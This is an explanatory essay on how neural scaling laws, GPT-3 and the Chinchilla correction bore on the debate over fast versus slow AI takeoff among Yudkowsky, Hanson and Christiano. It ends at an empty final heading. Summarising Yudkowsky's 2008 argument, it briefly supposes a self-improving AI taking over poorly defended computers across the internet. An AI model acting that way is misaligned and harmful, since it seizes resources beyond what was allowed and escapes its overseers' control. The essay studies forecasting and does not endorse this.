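# How GPT-3 and neural scaling laws were read in the dispute over AI takeoff speed, 2020 to 2022

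## What each side expected before GPT-3

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have disagreed for years about how long it would last. Some expect days or months, while others expect years, with large effects on the economy along the way. In 2020, OpenAI researchers provided a new kind of evidence when they found that the prediction error of language models (programs that learn to guess the next piece of a text) falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power for training. Later that year they extended the curve with GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Both those who expected gradual progress and those who expected a sudden leap took these results as support for their view.

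Both camps had formed their views before GPT-3, mostly without language models in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contributed most to the view that AI would advance in a sudden leap. The economist Robin Hanson argued against him in a long debate in 2008. Gradualists expected AI's ability and impact to rise continuously, with slightly weaker systems preceding each powerful one. By early 2020 the best-known gradualist was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI.

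### Why the speed matters

Much of the argument took place on the forum LessWrong, whose reference page *AI Takeoff* contrasts a "soft" takeoff, in which a general AI improves itself over years or decades, with a "hard" one. The more common terms are "slow" and "fast". A slow takeoff lasts years and has large visible effects along the way, while a fast one lasts days to months.

Takeoff speed drew interest largely because of what it implies for safety. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the usual reasoning. In a slow takeoff, people can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes dangerous. Researchers can test systems a little below human level and correct what went wrong, and governments have time to get involved. The drawback is that the outcome depends on competition among many companies and states, with nobody in charge. In a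 fast takeoff there is little warning, and researchers have to work out how to control such a system before it exists, without trial and error. However, whoever builds the first one may have complete control over what follows. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore tend to focus on technical work now, while those who expect a slow one care more about steering governments and companies.

Hanson, who doubts that takeoff will be fast, has explained why expecting a fast takeoff leads people to start preparing early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he supposes that human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it could arrive all at once, at any moment, the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing. If it arrives through many small steps, people can tell roughly how far along they are, and the chance of covering the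 whole remaining distance next year is much lower.

The speed of a takeoff also doesn't fully determine how much warning outsiders get. Near the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson said that if a takeoff lasted two years and outsiders noticed after one, the world would have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is hard but not unheard-of.

### Yudkowsky's picture in 2008

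The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky ran for several weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared, and MIRI later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to Yudkowsky's central prediction of a very fast, local takeoff, in which one AI system improves itself far beyond all others in weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from optimization, by which he means finding rare good designs in a huge space of possible ones. Natural selection and human engineers both do this. Through nearly all of history, he argued, whatever did the searching stayed much the same while its products improved. Evolution produced cats without cats changing how evolution worked, and scientists built better instruments and methods while using the same kind of brain. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would break this pattern, because each improvement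 would also make it better at finding further improvements.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, uses a bond to illustrate how feedback changes growth. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If the owner reinvests the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and is therefore exponential, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that a chain of such feedbacks would either peter out, because improvements failed to produce further improvements, or accelerate explosively ("go foom"). A gradual course between the two would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect one.

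The bond equation does not establish that conclusion by itself, as a reader pointed out under the post. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by m, and m can take any value, so y doubles about every 23 years if m is 0.03 per year and about every 23 hours if m is 0.03 per hour. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had no grounds for ruling out a six-month takeoff when he admitted he could not calculate the trajectory. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing where an asteroid will go. He thought the range of speeds humans could manage was narrow, and he expected a self-improving machine to fall outside it, either slower or faster. The same reader replied that the machine would be tied to human speeds at first, because humans would do the early work on it and it would depend on the human economy for parts. That seems a fair point about the first years, but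 it leaves open what happens once the machine no longer needs human help.

Yudkowsky thought one project could get far ahead of the others because he saw intelligence as mostly a matter of architecture. He wrote in one of his last posts in the debate that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights". His model case was the Bayes net, a way of representing causes and effects as a diagram with probabilities attached. On this view, a small group might find the last missing idea, a key insight that would by itself bring a large gain in ability, while everyone else was still building much weaker systems.

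Yudkowsky thought the benefit of more computing power depended on the algorithm. With a stupid algorithm, he expected even thousands of times more hardware to bring only a modest gain. He said he would not fear Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts that programmers had entered by hand, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He expected a much larger gain with a better design. As an example, he imagined an AI that is already improving itself, but so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years, until it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Ten thousand times the hardware might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but that could be enough to start a runaway process, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

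He also described what people now call an overhang, a stock of unused resources that could produce a sudden gain once someone finds a way to use it. Hardware was far ahead of the theory of how to make it think, so getting the theory right could cause such a gain.

He looked mainly to human evolution for evidence. The human brain is about three times as large as that of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. He inferred that extra computing power keeps helping on the way to human intelligence, provided that the software also keeps improving. He also thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans might point to a threshold at which a few last changes turn a fairly good mind into a vastly better one. He called this only a light suggestion, since millions of years separate the two species and many adaptations could have added up.

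### Hanson's objections

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results to itself, and become able to dominate most industries. He then asked why this had not happened to Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone what computers would become, yet his group did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a few key insights are never enough, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use such tools.

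Yudkowsky found the comparison astonishing, because Engelbart's mouse did not make Engelbart any cleverer, whereas an AI could use its own output to improve itself. Hanson was unconvinced that this feedback gave machines a larger cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools already have. He also argued that leaks of information, which let others copy what worked, were the main reason the first farmers and the first industrialists did not wipe out everybody else. He saw no reason for AI firms to be much better at keeping secrets.

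They also disagreed about how much knowledge mattered. Before founding Cyc, Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could revise some of its own rules. Its progress stalled, and Lenat concluded that architecture was overrated and that machines learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. If Lenat was right, even an AI with a brilliant new design would have to acquire an enormous amount of knowledge before it could do much, which would make a sudden leap by one project less likely. Hanson also expected AIs that could use Cyc's orderly database to come well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing.

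The two debated again, in person, in June 2011. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) still thought it quite unlikely that one team would find an architectural innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination within a few weeks. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but fewer people voted the second time, so it is hard to conclude much from the result.

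Hanson's 2019 interview with AI Impacts comes closest to showing his position just before GPT-3. He said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He focused on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it arrives in a few large pieces. He said that citations to research papers do not concentrate in a handful of breakthroughs in any field, and that the best locomotives since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but no bigger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. Among the things he said would change his mind were evidence of big innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance and evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

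### Christiano's test

Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* without relying on Hanson's claim that intelligence consists of many separate tools. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and this weaker system will already have almost as large an effect on the world. He made the claim testable by predicting that world output will complete a doubling within some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is a little under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. He described the fast alternative as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, in passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano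 (2021) later reprinted with comments. He replied to the example of chimpanzees and humans that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring a large gain there, while AI developers will be working on usefulness all along and will pick up such gains early. "Slow" is a slightly misleading word for this view, because Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before the most powerful systems exist. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

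### What a language model's loss measures

The quantity that OpenAI's researchers plotted in 2020, called the loss, does not appear in any of these arguments. A language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next word (in practice, often a fragment of a word). After "She stirred her coffee with a", a model might give "spoon" a probability of one half, "fork" one eighth and "pencil" one sixty-fourth. The model then takes a penalty of 1 bit if the next word is "spoon", 3 bits if it is "fork" and 6 bits if it is "pencil". The penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is the average penalty over a large amount of text, and lower is better.

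Perplexity restates the same error as 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits per word is a perplexity of 8, which is what a model would score if it always gave eight words, including the correct one, an equal probability. Researchers also divide the total penalty by the number of letters and spaces to get bits per character.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. Training adjusts the model only to lower its loss. People usually want the model to do something else, such as translate correctly or get the right answer to a sum. Researchers call a test of such an ability a downstream task. Ordinary text consists mostly of common words and phrases, so a model can lower its average loss a good deal without getting any better at arithmetic.

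Christiano's test concerns world output. A gradualist can infer smooth growth in output from a smooth loss curve only if lower loss brings steadily better performance on downstream tasks, and better performance brings steadily larger economic effects. In Yudkowsky's view, a measured quantity can rise smoothly while what the system can do changes abruptly. He was inclined to read the growth of the human brain this way.

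After GPT-3, people also asked whether the success of scaling was evidence against a takeoff driven by insight. If a laboratory can get most of the way to general intelligence by making a known design larger, it does not need a secret idea, and rivals with enough money can follow it. That removes one reason to expect a single project to pull far ahead, but not every reason, since Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that more hardware could set off a jump once the design was good enough. Hanson's side also had to explain GPT-3, because a single program that learns many skills from ordinary human writing looks very little like a collection of separate tools. Hanson had also expected the approach of Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, to succeed first.

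## How loss falls with scale, and what GPT-3 added

Both camps cited the same curve, which a group at OpenAI published in January 2020. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) measured how a language model's loss changes with the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from, and the compute used to train it.

### How Kaplan and colleagues fitted the curves

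Nearly all their models were Transformers, the type of neural network used in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The smallest had 768 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 1.5 billion. These counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn pieces of text into numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them. The text came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted, and contained about 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The group measured the loss on 660 million tokens that it had kept out of training.

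To see the effect of size alone, the researchers trained models of many sizes on the full text until the loss had nearly stopped falling. To see the effect of data, they trained a single design on smaller and smaller portions of the text, down to 22 million tokens, and stopped each run when the loss on the reserved text no longer improved.

They calculated compute from the other two quantities. To make a prediction, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Calculating the adjustments during training takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. For each amount of compute, they then picked the model size that reached the lowest loss. The compute curve therefore describes the best run at each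 amount of compute, which is usually better than what a developer gets by choosing a model size without such measurements.

When they plotted the results with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to straight lines. A straight line on such axes means a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. They fitted three:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

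L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

L is the loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), and C is compute in petaflop/s-days (1 petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). Each formula holds only while the quantity in it is what limits the model's performance. The large constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning, so the exponents are more informative. The fits covered a hundred-million-fold range of compute, a million-fold range of model size, and a little over a hundredfold range of data.

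The shape of a Transformer had little effect on its loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. The LSTM, an older design, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did, but was worse at predicting later ones.

### What an exponent of 0.05 means

Under the third formula, multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^(−0.05). Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and 100 times lowers it by about 21%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

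Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = constant − 0.05 log C, which is a straight line. Each equal step to the right on the chart multiplies compute by the same factor, so the compute needed for each further improvement climbs steeply even though progress looks steady. The table shows this for a model that starts at a loss of 3.0 nats and improves by 0.3 nats at a time.

| Loss (nats per token) | Compute relative to the start | Increase over the row above |
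|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | |
| 2.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 times |
| 2.4 | 87 | 10.5 times |
| 2.1 | 1,250 | 14.5 times |
| 1.8 | 27,000 | 22 times |

If the first run cost $1,000, the first improvement of 0.3 nats would cost about $7,000 more, and the fourth about $26 million more. Kaplan and colleagues noted these diminishing returns. The benefits don't necessarily diminish too, because the formula doesn't determine how much an 11% lower loss is worth.

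The same fits implied that developers with more compute should put most of it into a larger model, because the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27. The group also calculated where the formulas must fail. If the text grows that slowly, the loss predicted by the compute formula eventually drops below what the data formula allows. The two predictions cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the group warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

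### GPT-3 as a test of the curve

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged but made the model 117 times larger, with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. They also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters. They trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. By the rule above, training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3.14 × 10^23. That is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, roughly a third of the compute by which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down.

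The loss stayed on the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. This is better evidence than a close fit to old data, because the curve could have bent, as some well-informed people expected. The writer Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, had thought the results of several other large models showed that returns were already falling off, and expected that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. At OpenAI, Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted continued gains, and the company used their scaling laws to help plan the model. Still, the far end of the curve is based on one run. The next largest model had 13 billion parameters and used about a fourteenth of the compute, so a small irregularity between the two would be hard to see.

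GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text that researchers use to compare language models. The best earlier result without training on that collection was GPT-2's 35.8. The same improvement looks much larger in perplexity, which fell 43%, than in bits per word, which fell about 16%, from about 5.2 to 4.4.

Few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt, drew more attention. Brown and colleagues tested each model in three settings. In the zero-shot setting it got only an instruction, in the one-shot setting an instruction and one worked example, and in the few-shot setting as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stayed fixed in all three. Until then, good results on a task had usually required further training on thousands of examples.

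Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with model size without examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and faster with them (few-shot), so larger models gained more from the examples. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Giving examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, but raised GPT-3's from 76% to 86%. The previous record was 68%. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64% with no examples, 68% with one and 71% with many. With many examples, it beat a system that had trained on the task and could look things up in 21 million documents.

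Scores on individual tests varied a good deal around the average, which Brown and colleagues warned against treating as a rigorous measure. GPT-3 did little better than guessing on two of the three parts of ANLI, where the model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that specially trained systems still led on some other tests, but also that few-shot learning had been mostly absent in GPT-2. A reader in 2020 could find support for either camp in the GPT-3 paper, because the loss had fallen as expected and a seemingly new ability had appeared along the way.

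### The Chinchilla correction

In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their models far too large for the amount of text they trained on. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In their most direct experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes for each, giving the smaller ones more text so that the total compute stayed the same. For each budget, a middle size reached the lowest loss, because smaller models had too little capacity and larger ones had seen too little text. The best model size and the best amount of text both grew roughly as the square root of compute.

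Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased each about 3.2 times. The difference compounds, and after a thousandfold increase in compute, a model sized by the older rule would be about five times larger than one sized by the newer rule.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had run their experiments. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, which normally get smaller towards the end of the run to improve the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model, and a loss measured partway through such a run is worse than the final loss of a run planned to stop there. Their figures therefore made training on less text look less effective than it was,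 which tilted the result towards larger models. Many of their models also had under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the trend as models grew. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites two later analyses that found another cause. They showed that the exponent for model size changes considerably depending on whether embeddings are counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings out, although they make up a large share of a small model's parameters.

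DeepMind tested the new rule on a large model. Its earlier language model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the new analysis recommended 40 to 70 billion parameters, so DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It also did better on 58 of 62 BIG-bench tasks and, being smaller, took less compute to run. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, which is only about 4% less loss. Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some of that text, so even this small gain could be overstated.

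GPT-3, like Gopher, was trained on too little data for its size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts both at one to two tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. It adds that developers now often go well past 20 because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to use. The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of using the model afterwards.

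The 2020 work was right that loss would keep falling smoothly with compute, and it did so as far as GPT-3. But the work's advice about model size, drawn from the same experiments, was off by a widening margin, and several companies followed it for two years. Their models all improved on earlier ones, so the error was not obvious from the trend. A fitted curve describes one way of training, and a better method can reach a lower loss with the same compute. For takeoff, this means that a smooth past curve does not rule out a sudden gain from a change in method.

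### Three terms instead of one

Hoffmann and colleagues also replaced the single power law with a formula that has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It should be above zero because language is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model can't predict with certainty whether the next word after "She stirred her coffee with a" will be "spoon" or "fork". The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited training text.

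The constants DeepMind published needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of DeepMind's charts, excluded five outliers and fitted the formula again. The published constants fitted the points poorly. They also implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Rounding in the paper caused part of the error. The rest came from a setting that made the fitting program stop too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. Stopping early also made the stated margins of error too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

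The last three rows of the table below come from putting the two models' sizes and token counts into each version of the formula, with DeepMind's unrounded constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α (model size) | 406 and 0.339 | 482 and 0.348 |
| B and β (text) | 411 and 0.285 | 2,085 and 0.366 |
| Gopher's loss | 1.97 | 2.00 |
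| Chinchilla's loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's distance from the floor | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The two versions give nearly the same losses for existing models. Both also imply that Gopher would have needed roughly twice as much text, and therefore twice the compute, to match Chinchilla. They differ more on how much improvement is left, since the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor is nearly 50% larger with the original constants.

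Including a floor changes the worked example above. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and text, either version gives a loss only about 3% lower. The older exponent of 0.05 would give a loss 11% lower, which, with the corrected constants, is below the floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their lines had to level off somewhere, but saw no sign of it in their data. They suggested that the distance from the floor might be a better measure of progress than the loss, and that even a small decrease in it could bring a considerable gain in ability. If they were right, we can infer little from a flattening loss curve about whether abilities are flattening too.

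### Whether loss still follows such laws

Later work has mostly supported the practical advice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that DeepMind's parameter counts could be read in three ways, which differed by up to 15%, and repeated the analysis with each. The best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately distorted the counts, the main results held even with sizeable errors, although some kinds of error, such as adding a constant to every count, made the best ratio change as compute grew.

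Predictions far beyond the data are much less secure. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the usual method to fit the three-term formula to four sets of training results from earlier research, including one from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that matched the same results at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of the spread came from fitting programs that had not found the best answer, but they showed on artificial data that it can remain even among fits within 1% of the best. The spread is so wide partly because the curves are so flat that a small difference in predicted loss becomes a large difference in the compute needed to reach it.

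Mlodozeniec and Frei still describe scaling laws as an important tool for developers of the most advanced models, who use them to choose designs and divide up compute. The published evidence supports this use, since loss still falls along curves of this general form and is fairly predictable a moderate distance ahead. A forecast several hundred times beyond the largest run is much less reliable than the neat line on the chart makes it look, and forecasts about takeoff usually extend at least that far.

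### What the curve leaves out

Nobody had a good explanation for the curve in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and that without one it was hard to say when to trust them. Six years later there are several partial explanations. A common one is that the curve reflects a power law already present in language, where a few patterns are very frequent and many are rare. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Effective Frontiers*. In their account, a model learns the frequent patterns first, and its remaining loss comes from the rare ones it has not yet learned. They derive both OpenAI's and DeepMind's laws from this account, as solutions to the same problem when different resources are limited.

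However, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that loss still followed scaling laws when they trained Transformers on random walks through networks of points, where the data contained no such power law. The pattern in language therefore can't be the whole explanation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, note that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for a modern language model. They predict them by measuring how quickly the link between two tokens in a text weakens with distance, and how much each additional stretch of context helps predict the next token. Their predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of text, but apply only when the amount of data limits performance. The relation between loss and compute, which matters most for takeoff,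 therefore still lacks a comparable derivation.

The formulas also have no term for what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues raised this themselves, comparing loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without showing which new technologies are behind the growth. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, agreed that lower loss tends to go with better results on average. They thought this made large models a safer investment, even though nobody could forecast particular skills and GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers had appeared quite abruptly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, report that even when loss follows a smooth curve, performance on some tasks improves steadily with scale while performance on others levels off or gets worse, and they argue that no simple formula fits them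 all.

The formulas also contain no dates, while takeoff speed concerns time and Christiano's test is defined in years. Under the compute law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by the same 11% whether developers take six months or ten years to get it. Forecasting when the loss will fall requires a separate estimate of how fast training budgets will grow and chips and methods will improve. A model can therefore lie exactly on the curve of loss against compute and still arrive years earlier than people would have expected from past progress.

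## Whether GPT-3 was ahead of the trend

Whether GPT-3 came early depends on how quickly language models had been improving from year to year. Christiano said in 2021 that GPT-3 was much closer to what he had expected than to Yudkowsky's view, and others who leaned toward his side tried to support this with measurements.

### How to measure a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had worked out a method for such comparisons before GPT-3 existed. It expresses a sudden gain as the number of years of ordinary progress that arrived at once. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers first choose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one person can gin in a day, and collect the best values over time. For each new record, they estimate how fast the record had been improving before, usually assuming a straight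 line or exponential growth. For a straight line, the calculation is:

years ahead of trend = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and reached 600 units five years ago, and an invention now raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took only five, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend.

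AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large one if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher also judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

AI Impacts applied this method to 38 trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last revised substantially in April 2020, a month before GPT-3. It found a jump of ten years or more in 20 of them, and ten events that each produced a large, robust jump. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures overstate how common jumps are in technology generally.

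Two of the cases came from AI. The rating of the best chess program showed no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. The error rate in image recognition also showed none when AlexNet won the main competition in 2012, although there were only two earlier years for comparison. AlexNet drew much of the field to neural networks, so a result can change the direction of a field without counting as a discontinuity.

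The answer can also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth had been hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate kept rising.

### The Penn Treebank estimate

Matthew Barnett, who had written many forecasting questions about AI, compared GPT-3 with the earlier trend in a chart of the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank by date. He posted it under the published 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reprints it. Barnett thought the chart showed a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one. He estimated that the field, at its ordinary pace, would have reached GPT-3's score of 20.5 in about one or two more years.

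The chart came from a notebook whose method Barnett explained in *Forecasting progress in language models*. He took record results from Papers With Code, a website where researchers submit their scores, and fitted straight lines to the prediction error over time. He fitted each benchmark twice, once with a point for each new record and once with a point every 14 days for the record at that time, which gives more weight to records that stood longer. He chose perplexity as his measure partly because it is hard to score well on without predicting text well, and partly because it had closely tracked how sensible and specific people found the answers of Google's chatbot Meena.

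GPT-3 improved by 0.8 bits per word on GPT-2, which had scored 35.8 about fifteen months earlier. If GPT-2 is the previous point and GPT-3 was one or two years early, ordinary progress must have been roughly 0.25 to 0.35 bits a year. For GPT-3 to meet AI Impacts' threshold of ten years early, ordinary progress would have to have been about 0.07 bits a year. Even if Barnett's estimate were wrong by a factor of three, GPT-3 would not be a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

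The estimate of one or two years is less secure. Barnett pointed out that the submissions were unreliable and incomplete, that he had tried only straight lines, and that many recent records came from models with extra training data, which could be considered cheating. The pace also varied a lot between benchmarks, so how early GPT-3 looks depends on which benchmark sets the trend. Barnett extended each line to 0.6 bits per character, a low estimate of how unpredictable English is. When he fitted the lines to one point per record, half of them reached that level by June 2022, but the line for the character-level version of the Penn Treebank didn't reach it until 2034.

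Gwern replied that the impact of GPT-3 had nothing to do with its perplexity on this benchmark, and that the continuation of the trend was itself news. In his view, a long trend is made up of many S-shaped curves, one for each method. Each method improves quickly and then levels off, so the trend continues only if somebody finds a new method in time. Many people had expected simple scaling to level off, and it had not. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* accepts this but points out that it is compatible with Christiano's claim, since progress can depend on new methods and still be gradual. That seems right. Gwern's argument is a reason to be less sure that any trend will continue, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 was ahead of the trend.

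### What forecasters had expected

Yudkowsky had suggested that the people persuaded by Christiano's essay had also been surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3. Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many volunteers, offers a loose test of this, because its forecasters tended to side with Christiano. In 2022 they put a 69% chance on his prediction that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year.

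The most relevant question from before GPT-3 is Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?*. The combined forecast of its 33 forecasters was 39.6, which was more optimistic than the official answer of 50.1. Their error probably had more to do with the question's rules than with their view of AI, because GPT-2 had already scored 35.8 that year and the question evidently did not count results like GPT-2's.

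The mismatch also matters for Barnett's chart. There were two records in 2019, depending on which models one allowed, and they were about half a bit per word apart. GPT-3's improvement is 0.8 bits per word measured from GPT-2 and 1.3 measured from the other record, a perplexity of 50.1. Some of the apparently fast trend could come from switching between the two kinds of record.

In February 2020, three months before GPT-3, Barnett (2020) asked, in *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?*, about a model nearly 600 times the size of GPT-3. The final forecast was 90%, and the question resolved yes in March 2022. That forecast is weak evidence of what people believed before GPT-3, because most of the forecasting period came afterward. Anyone who already thought such a model likely should not have been astonished by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, though the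 forecast was about the model's size and not its ability.

Forecasts made after GPT-3 were close, and slightly too cautious:

| Test and date | Forecasters | Forecast perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word, January 2022 | 41 | 21.4 | 20.25 |
| WikiText-103, February 2023, no extra training data | 26 | 15.5 | 14.8 |

The first row comes from Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021) and the second from a similar Metaculus question about WikiText-103 (2021). Both forecasts were off by less than a tenth of a bit per word. GPT-3 was already well known by then, so these results show that forecasters could extend a known trend by a year or two, not that they had predicted GPT-3.

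Interest in the Penn Treebank faded. In *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*, Barnett (2021) asked what the record would be at the end of 2024, and only 18 people answered. They expected a perplexity of 19.9, barely better than GPT-3's, and Metaculus annulled the question.

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* is much broader. It draws on 259 AI questions and uses the combined forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. It found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. None of this supports the idea that Metaculus forecasters were caught by surprise, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-3 surprised them. Few people took part, and it isn't clear what question from 2019 would have counted as predicting GPT-3.

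### A jump in technology or a jump in spending

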